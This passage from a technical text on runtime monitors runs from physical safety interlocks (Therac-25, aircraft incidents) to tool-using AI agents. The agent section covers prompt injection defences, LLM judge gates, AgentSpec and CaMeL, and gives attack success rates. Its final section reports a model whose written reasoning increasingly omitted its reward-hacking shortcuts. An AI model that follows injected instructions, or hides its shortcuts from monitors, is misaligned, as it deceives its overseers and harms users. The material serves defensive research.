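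Without isolation, an enforcer that receives every action can still give wrong answers. In the automaton for "no *Send* after *FileRead*", one variable records whether the program has read a file. A program that can reset this variable can read a file and then send its contents. A controller can also corrupt the enforcer by accident. Suppose the cart's controller writes past the end of a list and changes the limiter's maximum from 2.0 to 20. The limiter keeps running and lets the command of 3.0 through.

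Engineers can block the rest of the program from writing to the enforcer's variables, which prevents it from corrupting them by accident. This does not help if the whole computer crashes.

### Four things a monitor can share with the controller

A monitor can be independent in some respects and not in others:

| | Cart's limiter | Brake box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reads the controller's own variable | Has its own wheel sensor |
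| Computing | Runs in the controller's program | Has its own processor |
| Acting | Uses the controller's link to the motor drive | Has its own brake |
| Specification | Follows the cart's requirements document | Follows the same document, unless someone writes another |

**Sensing.** The robot monitor by Woodman and colleagues shares the controller's view of the world, so if that view does not include a person, neither will react. According to Masson, the monitor also intervenes when its observations are very uncertain. This helps with an obviously noisy sensor, but not with one that gives a steady wrong reading. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when everything after it exists in several different versions. Their example is the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330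 near Learmonth, Australia, which was caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data.

RoboX, the tour-guide robot mentioned in the first section, had a monitor on separate hardware. A Swiss company built eleven of these robots (Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues, *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*). They ran for 12 hours a day at the Swiss National Exhibition from 15 May to 20 October 2002. They travelled more than 3,315 km and interacted with 686,000 visitors (Siegwart and colleagues, *Robox at Expo.02*, 2003). This is good evidence that robots with such a monitor can work in a crowd for months, but weaker evidence that the monitor itself was effective, because the robots also had other safety mechanisms.

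**Acting.** Masson describes a design by Kane and Koopman with two kinds of stop. After a violation, the controller itself first attempts a soft stop. If the system has not reached a safe state in time, a reliable hard stop follows. On the cart, the controller could slow down gently enough to keep the boxes in place, and the brake box would act only if that failed.

The soft stop does not work if the controller is faulty, so the hard stop has to allow for a controller that ignores the request and keeps accelerating. If the brake box waits 0.1 seconds, the cart can gain another 0.15 m/s, and the threshold drops from 1.6 to 1.45 m/s. If it waits a second, the threshold drops to 0.1 m/s, which makes the cart useless. Kane and Koopman avoid this problem by tolerating brief violations, but that works only if a brief violation does no harm.

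An independent monitor also needs its own way to get a response. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier was responsible for sending commands to the pumps, but a fault prevented it from sending anything. A separate device also measured the fuel and generated a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

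**Specification.** In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The specification for a monitor that checked one of the aircraft's data buses treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reported a faulty bus, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the displays. A second computer running the same rule would also have reported a faulty bus.

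Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is acceptably safe, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. On the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed between the tanks could have raised an alarm much earlier than one that checked for low fuel.

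### The Therac-25

Manufacturers may remove independent checks because software seems to make them unnecessary. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited did this with the Therac-25, a machine that treats cancer with radiation. Hospitals installed eleven, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, government files and other documents.

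The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, and equipment in the beam's path converted it into X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were based on machines that could work without a computer, and they kept those machines' hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

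In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already set up the beam for X-rays and did not register the change, while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently had no check for such a mismatch.

The patient should have received 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The instruments that measured the dose saturated, and the display showed 6 units instead of the requested 202, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April, the same error overdosed a second patient at the same hospital, who died three weeks later.

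The Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. He found that certain ways of editing the settings triggered the bug, but independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. The same error killed patients on the Therac-25, which is strong evidence for independent checks. The circuits also helped to hide the bug, since the fuses had been blowing since the machine arrived. An independent monitor should therefore also record why it intervened.

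In September 1985, after the second accident, a consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL instead improved the switches that the computer used to check the position, and claimed this reduced the hazard by at least five orders of magnitude. Four more patients received overdoses before AECL announced new hardware protection in 1987. The new protection included a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high.

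AECL's later safety analysis treated any combination of software faults as a single event. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, part of the same investigation, it did not count on the software to limit the effects of its own faults. Under this rule, the cart's limiter would not count as protection against a fault in the controller's program. Separate hardware is not automatically independent either. In *The Therac-25*, a review 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

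### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Two safety systems that each fail in one emergency out of 1,000 may fail together more often than once in a million emergencies, the rate we get by multiplying. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that we cannot assume such programs fail independently, because some situations are difficult for every program.

Suppose 1% of emergencies are difficult, and each system fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each system then fails in one emergency out of 1,000, as before. But both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 emergencies. This is 100 times the rate that the simple multiplication gives.

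Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplying probabilities is justified if one system is so simple that it may have no faults. The idea came from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software.

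Let *p_A* be the probability that the complex system A fails in a randomly chosen emergency. Let *p_B* be the probability that the simple system B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. The argument is:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
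3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it tells us nothing about whether A will fail in this particular emergency. We can therefore multiply the probabilities.

P(both fail) ≤ *p_A* × *p_B*

The third step would be wrong for two ordinary systems, because when one fails, the emergency is more likely to be difficult.

Assessors do not know *p_A* and *p_B*, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such concerns into a number *C*, the probability of a fault common to both systems. They assume that both systems always fail if there is such a fault:

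P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P_A* × *P_B*

*P_A* and *P_B* are the assessors' estimates for the case without a common fault. In their example, *C* is 10⁻⁵, *P_A* is 10⁻³ and *P_B* is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows what happens if we change only *P_B*:

| Probability that B is imperfect | Upper limit on failures per 100,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| 1 (B adds nothing) | 101 |
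| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 |

Even with a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the limit is about 50 times lower than without B. Verifying B further achieves little, because common faults then account for nearly all the remaining risk.

The brake box watches continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby use rates for monitors of this kind:

rate of missed violations ≤ *M*₁ + *F_A* × *P_B*₁

*F_A* is the rate at which the controller breaks the rule, and *P_B*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these violations. *M*₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share. Suppose the cart's controller breaks the speed rule once in 1,000 hours, *P_B*₁ is 1%, and shared parts cause a failure once in a million hours. The limit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one missed violation in about 91,000 hours. If the monitor instead used the controller's wheel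 sensor, and that sensor caused a failure once in 10,000 hours, the limit would be one in about 9,100 hours.

### The cost of unneeded interventions

Every added monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. For the brake box, the corresponding formula is

rate of unneeded interventions ≤ *M*₂ + *F_B*₂ × *P_B*₂

*P_B*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, *F_B*₂ is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them, and *M*₂ again covers shared parts. To compare designs, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rates of missed violations and unneeded interventions by the loss each one causes and add the results.

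If the box has a 1% chance of such a fault, and the fault would stop the cart once in 100 hours, the expected rate is one unneeded stop in 10,000 hours, plus any that shared parts cause. That is acceptable if a stop only delays the cart by a few seconds. If a stop endangers people, as the blank displays on Flight 903 did, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *P_B*₂ may have to be as low as one in a million. For faults that make the box miss violations, they consider a probability of one in 1,000 low enough for a large benefit. Extensive testing without a false alarm can justify relaxing the one-in-a-million requirement, because it shows that *F_B*₂ is small.

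### Can anyone estimate the probability of perfection?

*P_B* is a degree of belief about one design, based on how simple the design is, how thoroughly it has been verified and whether it has passed every test. Nobody can measure it by counting failures, because a single failure proves that the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that there is no experience with such estimates. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems as evidence.

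*C* is even harder to estimate, and it matters more once the monitor is good. It must also account for any link between the assessors' beliefs about the two systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues argue in a later paper on such pairs of systems that these beliefs will not be independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid *C* by using confidence levels instead. If we are 95% confident that *p_A* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p_B* is below 10⁻⁴, we can be at least 85% confident that the combined system fails less than once in 10⁸ emergencies. This holds even if the two beliefs are linked, but it leaves a 15% doubt and doesn't bound the failure rate if that doubt proves justified.

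Leveson and Turner are generally sceptical of very small probabilities because the calculations leave out whatever is hard to quantify. AECL's figures support this view. The formula at least includes the chance of a design fault, which AECL's first analysis left out. It is also cautious, since a faulty monitor would probably still catch many violations. It is therefore more useful for finding what limits a design than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

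For simplicity, the formula also leaves out worn-out hardware, such as the cart's brake pads. It doesn't account for errors in the monitor's rule either, so the monitor on Flight 903 would count as perfect. Littlewood and Rushby advise against including the quality of the rule in *P_B*, because a rule can fit reality well in some situations and badly in others, whereas a monitor is either perfect or not.

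### Certifying the monitor instead of the controller

For aircraft functions whose failure could be catastrophic, the target of one failure in a billion hours is based on a fleet's lifetime flying hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, then each of these 100 failures must occur less than once in 10⁹ hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. Testing cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate for a complex controller. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

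A small monitor is easier to certify because engineers can verify it formally or generate it from a formula with a proven procedure, like the one in the section on runtime verification. The aviation guideline ARP4754 suggests that a system can reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, with a Level A monitor and a main channel that only meets Level C, so the most expensive scrutiny goes to the smaller part. Littlewood and Rushby hope that similar reasoning could eventually support the certification of adaptive controllers, which regulators do not currently accept.

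How much certification work a monitor saves depends on what happens after it intervenes. A reactor can shut down and a cart can stop, but an aircraft that switches off a faulty subsystem needs another to take over, and engineers have to certify that one too. They also have to certify the monitor's sensors and actuators. For the brake box, these include the brake, which must be strong enough to hold the cart against the motor.

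A certified monitor also makes the controller easier to change. The cart's developers can rewrite the controller without repeating the safety argument for the brake box, because that argument doesn't depend on how the controller behaves. But it does rely on assumptions about the cart. If a stronger motor raised the maximum acceleration from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², the box would have to brake at 1.4 m/s instead of 1.6, and its certificate would no longer apply.

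## Tool-using AI agents: checks in the agent program and outside it

A tool-using AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The agent program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one for sending emails. The model outputs written reasoning and a tool call, for example *transfer(Ana, 300)*. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. These steps repeat until the model returns a final answer. The model and the program together are the controller, and the tool calls and their results form the trace.

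Unlike the cart's controller, an agent reads text written by strangers. An email or a web page may contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A monitor therefore has to handle tool calls that result from planted instructions as well as the agent's own mistakes.

### Where a check can sit

The cart's logger, limiter and brake box all have counterparts in tool-using agents. The agent program can log every step, and it can contain a gate that decides on each tool call before it runs. Other limits work outside the agent program. Permissions determine what the agent's account may do with a service. A sandbox is a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. A network proxy is a separate program that all of the agent's internet traffic must pass through.

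| Check | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Log in the agent loop | Reasoning, tool calls and results | Nothing |
| Gate in the agent loop | The same, before each call runs | Any call that passes through the loop |
| Permissions at a service | The account and the requested operation | Operations the account has no right to |
| Sandbox | Access to files, programs and devices | Access to anything outside the sandbox |
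| Network proxy | Destinations, and contents if it can decrypt them | Connections to destinations not on its list |

The gate has the most context because it can compare a call with the user's request. But it checks a call that runs a script as a single event, however many files the script changes. The sandbox can check every one of those file accesses, although it has no information about what the user wanted.

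A gate can enforce a limit of, for example, €500 per recipient per day by adding up the transfers it has allowed. If the bank enforces the limit instead, the limit also covers transfers by a script that uses the same account, and it still works if the agent program has a bug. However, the bank cannot tell a payment the user requested from one requested in a stranger's email.

A crash of the agent program is usually less dangerous than a crash on the cart, because the crashed program makes no more calls. However, anything the agent has already started, such as a script on a rented server, may keep running. The gate has crashed with the program and cannot stop the script, but the expiry of a one-hour permission still can.

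Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that runtime filtering alone can rarely make an agent with broad tool access safe, so designers should first restrict its tools, credentials, sandbox and network. For example, a rule that purchase orders may go only to approved suppliers is much easier to enforce on an agent that has only procurement tools and limited credentials.

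### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a gate can enforce at all. The running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

1. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap.
3. After the user revokes access, it must send nothing further.

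A program can check the second and third rules exactly. With a cap of €500, the gate works like this:

| Proposed call | Already sent to this recipient today | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| *transfer(Ana, 300)* | 0 | allows |
| *transfer(Ana, 250)* | 300 | blocks, because the total would be 550 |
| *transfer(Ben, 250)* | 0 | allows |
| *transfer(Ana, 200)* | 300 | allows, because the total is exactly 500 |
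| *send_email(Ana)*, after the user has revoked access | – | blocks |

The gate keeps one counter per recipient per day and gets the date from a trusted clock. It does not count blocked transfers, because they have no effect.

Ray proves that a gate with exact predicates can soundly and transparently enforce a rule if and only if at least one run complies with the rule, the rule is a safety property, and the gate can determine, for any finite trace, whether some continuation would still comply. When these conditions hold, the gate enforces the rule by blocking every call that would leave no compliant continuation.

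Conversely, a transparent gate cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Some run violates such a rule even though, after each call, the agent could still go on to comply. Transparency requires the gate to allow every one of those calls, so it allows the whole violating run.

Blocking a call is always safe in this model, because only calls that take effect can break a rule. The model suits bans and caps but not deadlines, which can be missed simply because time passes.

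A mistake in a set of rules can leave it unable to block anything, so an engineer may want to check for this before using the rules. Ray shows that no program can do this check for every set of rules if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. If the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, a program can always do the check, using memory polynomial in the size of the rules. Caps, quotas and rules such as "no email after revocation" all fit these restrictions.

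### Why a gate cannot hold payments back

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. An edit automaton could enforce it by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate must make a final decision on each call when the agent proposes it. Like the halting enforcer in the apple market, the gate must either allow a payment that may never be confirmed or block one that would have been.

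Holding back the payment doesn't work, for the same reason that holding back an email doesn't work when the program needs the reply. The agent usually needs the bank's receipt to continue. It can get the receipt only if the payment is made, and the gate cannot undo the payment afterward.

Designers can often reverse the order instead. "No payment before its confirmation" is a safety property, which a gate can enforce exactly. This works if the confirmation is the user's approval of the amount, but not if it is a notice to the recipient that the money has arrived.

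### When a fallible judge decides

Enforcing the first rule requires recognising personal data, which no simple program can do exactly. Developers often use a second language model as a judge. It gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. The gate blocks many harmless calls if the threshold is low and misses many violations if it is high.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to find the best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses. For each call, the method divides the probability of the judge's information if the call were a violation by its probability if the call were harmless. Among methods that use the same information, blocking the calls with the highest ratios gives the fewest false blocks for any permitted rate of misses. The bound from Wan and colleagues in the section on hidden states limits the sum of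 the two error rates, while this result gives the lowest possible value of one for every value of the other.

The trade-off varies a lot between judges. On 60 hand-written tool calls, Ray tested four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and set each threshold so that the gate should miss at most 10% of violations:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Violations missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
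| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

The smallest judge can hardly distinguish the two kinds of call, so it meets the target only by blocking everything. The 7-billion-parameter judge looks good enough to use, but Ray got worse results from a harder test, in which 23 judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With the same 10% target, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

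When Ray lowered the target to 5%, all 23 gates blocked every call because there were too few examples. The method sorts the scores of *n* known violations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1) × target, rounded down. Only half of the 35 goals were available for this, so *n* was 17 or 18, and 5% of 18 or 19 is less than one, which rounds down to zero. No score has position zero, so the gate has to block every call.

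A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 known violations. If the 5% has to cover a whole task of 20 calls, the simplest version of the method allows only 0.25% per call, which needs at least 399 known violations. Ray also gives a version that uses whole tasks as examples, so the 5% doesn't have to be divided among the calls. Both versions assume that future violations resemble the examples, which is doubtful if attackers can choose the text the judge reads.

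A judge also needs the right information. Ray constructed 123 pairs in which the call and all the text were identical, and only the source of the instruction differed. In one case it came from the user, and in the other from the output of a tool. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance here, like the brake box that could not tell whether a person was in the aisle. When the judges also saw the source, the 7-billion model ranked the pairs correctly about 97% of the time, the 3-billion model 56% and the smallest 50%. (A tie counts as half correct.)

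### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Developers often test a judge on recorded runs in which nothing blocked the agent, but in real use the agent reacts to being blocked. If the gate refuses a payment, one agent may report the problem to the user, while another may try to pay a different account.

Ray shows with a two-step example that such recordings may not be enough. Suppose agents A and B each make a harmful first call half the time, and the judge cannot tell which calls are harmful. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, A's second call is still harmless, but B's is harmful half the time. To rule out all harm, the gate has to block every first call from both agents and every second call from B. This blocks an average of 0.5 harmless calls per task for A and 1.0 for B. But recordings made without a gate look the same for both,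 because the agents behave differently only after a block.

Ray then tested gates on a running agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In each condition, the agent worked on 949 AgentDojo episodes that covered banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, all with injected instructions. A gate dropped any call that the judge scored at or above a threshold.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
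|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| 7-billion judge, high threshold | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |
| 3-billion judge, lower threshold | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant. The stricter gate lowered task completion most in the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. It blocked 85% of the calls in those episodes, and the completion rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. On the banking tasks it blocked 91% of the calls, but completion hardly changed (38.2% to 37.5%). The share of blocked calls is therefore a poor guide to how much a gate reduces usefulness.

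Gemma was the reference judge in the test on recorded text, but it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds on the two sets of tasks Ray tried. At the strictest threshold on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of the calls but cut successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

Ray also ran 389 episodes with and without a gate and compared each pair of runs. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some of them may be due to chance, though, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Without a gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

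The agent and the judges in these runs were small models by 2026 standards, so stronger models may well achieve a better trade-off. Testing with blocking switched on is necessary for models of any size.

### AgentSpec: rules in the agent loop

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a rule that asks the user for approval if the recipient is outside the user's family. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider its plan. The software hooks into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

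Wang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran Python code. They gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two of the categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw it was supposed to have. Without those two categories, the share is 91%, which fits the "over 90%" they report.

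The rules were much weaker on some risks than on others. They flagged only three of the 25 programs in the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs, as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

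The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. It carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions without rules, depending on the kind of hazard, and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% without rules to 54.3% with them. One rule, which allows pouring only into listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases.

The third was a self-driving system, which obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Both the rules and the scenarios came from an earlier project, FixDrive, so the test shows that AgentSpec can express such rules but not how well they work in new situations.

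Checking the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.1 for the robot, compared with 25.4 and 9.8 seconds for an average run. Asking the user adds a delay that depends on how quickly they answer.

Writing the rules is the larger burden, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. The generated rules flagged 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, which would mean that nearly all interventions were justified but 29% of the hazards got through. Elsewhere, it describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is inconsistent with a recall of 71%. One generated rule banned all pouring, even for watering plants.

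Ray classes AgentSpec as a gate with exact predicates. Its guarantee is therefore like the cart limiter's, which covers commands but not speed. The software reliably checks whether an object is on the list, but somebody has to make sure the list is right.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, makes it harder for untrusted text to influence which tool calls the agent makes. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one language model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, and writes a Python program that contains all the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text, for example by summarising an email.

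Suppose the user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The program fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them and emails the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add another email to the program. If the program contains an "if" statement, untrusted data can affect which branch runs, but both branches were in the plan from the start.

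Distorted data can still do harm when the plan is valid, so CaMeL also tracks where each value comes from and checks rules at each tool call. A rule can, for example, forbid emailing anything derived from private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read that data. Like "no *Send* after *FileRead*", this rule is stricter than the information-flow rule it replaces, so it also blocks some harmless emails.

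According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than methods that filter the available tools or mark untrusted text, and it cost comparatively little usefulness. Their own study concerns systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They extended AgentDojo to such systems and tested five language models, with CaMeL's rules about data switched off so that only the separation of plan and data was at work:

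| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL extended across agents | 0.0% |

The guarantee no longer holds, even though the figure is only 0.2%. When one agent passes text to another, the second treats it as a request from its user, even if part of it came from a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, every multi-agent system has this gap if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their extension sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the second agent's planning model never reads the data. This makes the agents less useful, but the loss is smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest.

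The next table puts the main results side by side. The tasks and agents differ, so it does not rank the methods:

| Method | Harm, without and with the method | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, hand-written rules, household robot | up to 79%, then 0% | 58.6%, then 54.3% |
| CaMeL extended across agents | 12.9%, then 0.0% | Modest loss with the strongest models |
| Ray's gate with the 3-billion judge | 4.7%, then 0.4% | 25.4%, then 18.0% |

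Neither AgentSpec's rules nor CaMeL's separation of plan and data depends on guessing whether a call is harmful, which probably helps explain why they reduce an agent's usefulness less than Ray's judge does. But somebody has to write AgentSpec's rules in advance, and CaMeL's separation does not stop a harmful request from the user. A judge or a person may still have to decide whether a call breaks a rule like "no personal data to strangers".

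### Which rules belong in the gate

Koch proposes six criteria for deciding whether a rule suits enforcement at runtime. It does if

- the harm has to be prevented before the action happens,
- the monitor can observe everything relevant in advance,
- somebody can write the rule precisely,
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement,
- mistakes are hard to undo, and
- the log can show clearly what the check did.

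Koch applies them to an agent that compares suppliers and drafts purchase orders for a company:

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime | Where Koch places it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders go only to approved suppliers | High | A restricted supplier directory and a check before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | A gate that waits for approval |
| The agent can reach only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials and a check on each tool |
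| The ranking of suppliers is fair and open to challenge | Low | The design of the ranking, audits and human review |
| Every change is traceable and repeatable | Medium to high | Logging during the run and storage afterwards |

The wording of the approval rule matters because two orders of €3,000 from the same supplier would both pass a check on single orders. If the company wants approval to depend on the total, the gate needs a counter for each supplier, like the one for Ray's daily cap.

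For the assistant's rule about personal data, the criteria conflict. Nobody can recall a sent email, so the check has to happen before sending, but recognising personal data takes judgement. Koch's default for ambiguous decisions with serious consequences is to ask a person. That is reasonable if the judge flags a few emails a day. If it flags 78% of all calls, as the strict gate in Ray's experiment did, the agent saves the user little or no work.

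### Written reasoning as evidence

A monitor in the agent loop can also read the model's reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the first harmful call. A gate that checks *transfer(Ana, 300)* examines the action that is about to take effect, whereas the reasoning is the model's own account, and the model can complete a task even if that account leaves something out. Relying on the reasoning is like having the cart's monitor use a speed calculated by the controller it monitors.

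Training can make this account less complete. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means earning a good grade on a task without solving it as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

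The model's reasoning omitted 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught about 89% of all shortcuts at first and 64% later. A monitor that counted words related to shortcuts would have been even more misleading, because those words became 61% less frequent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

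In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the agents people use.
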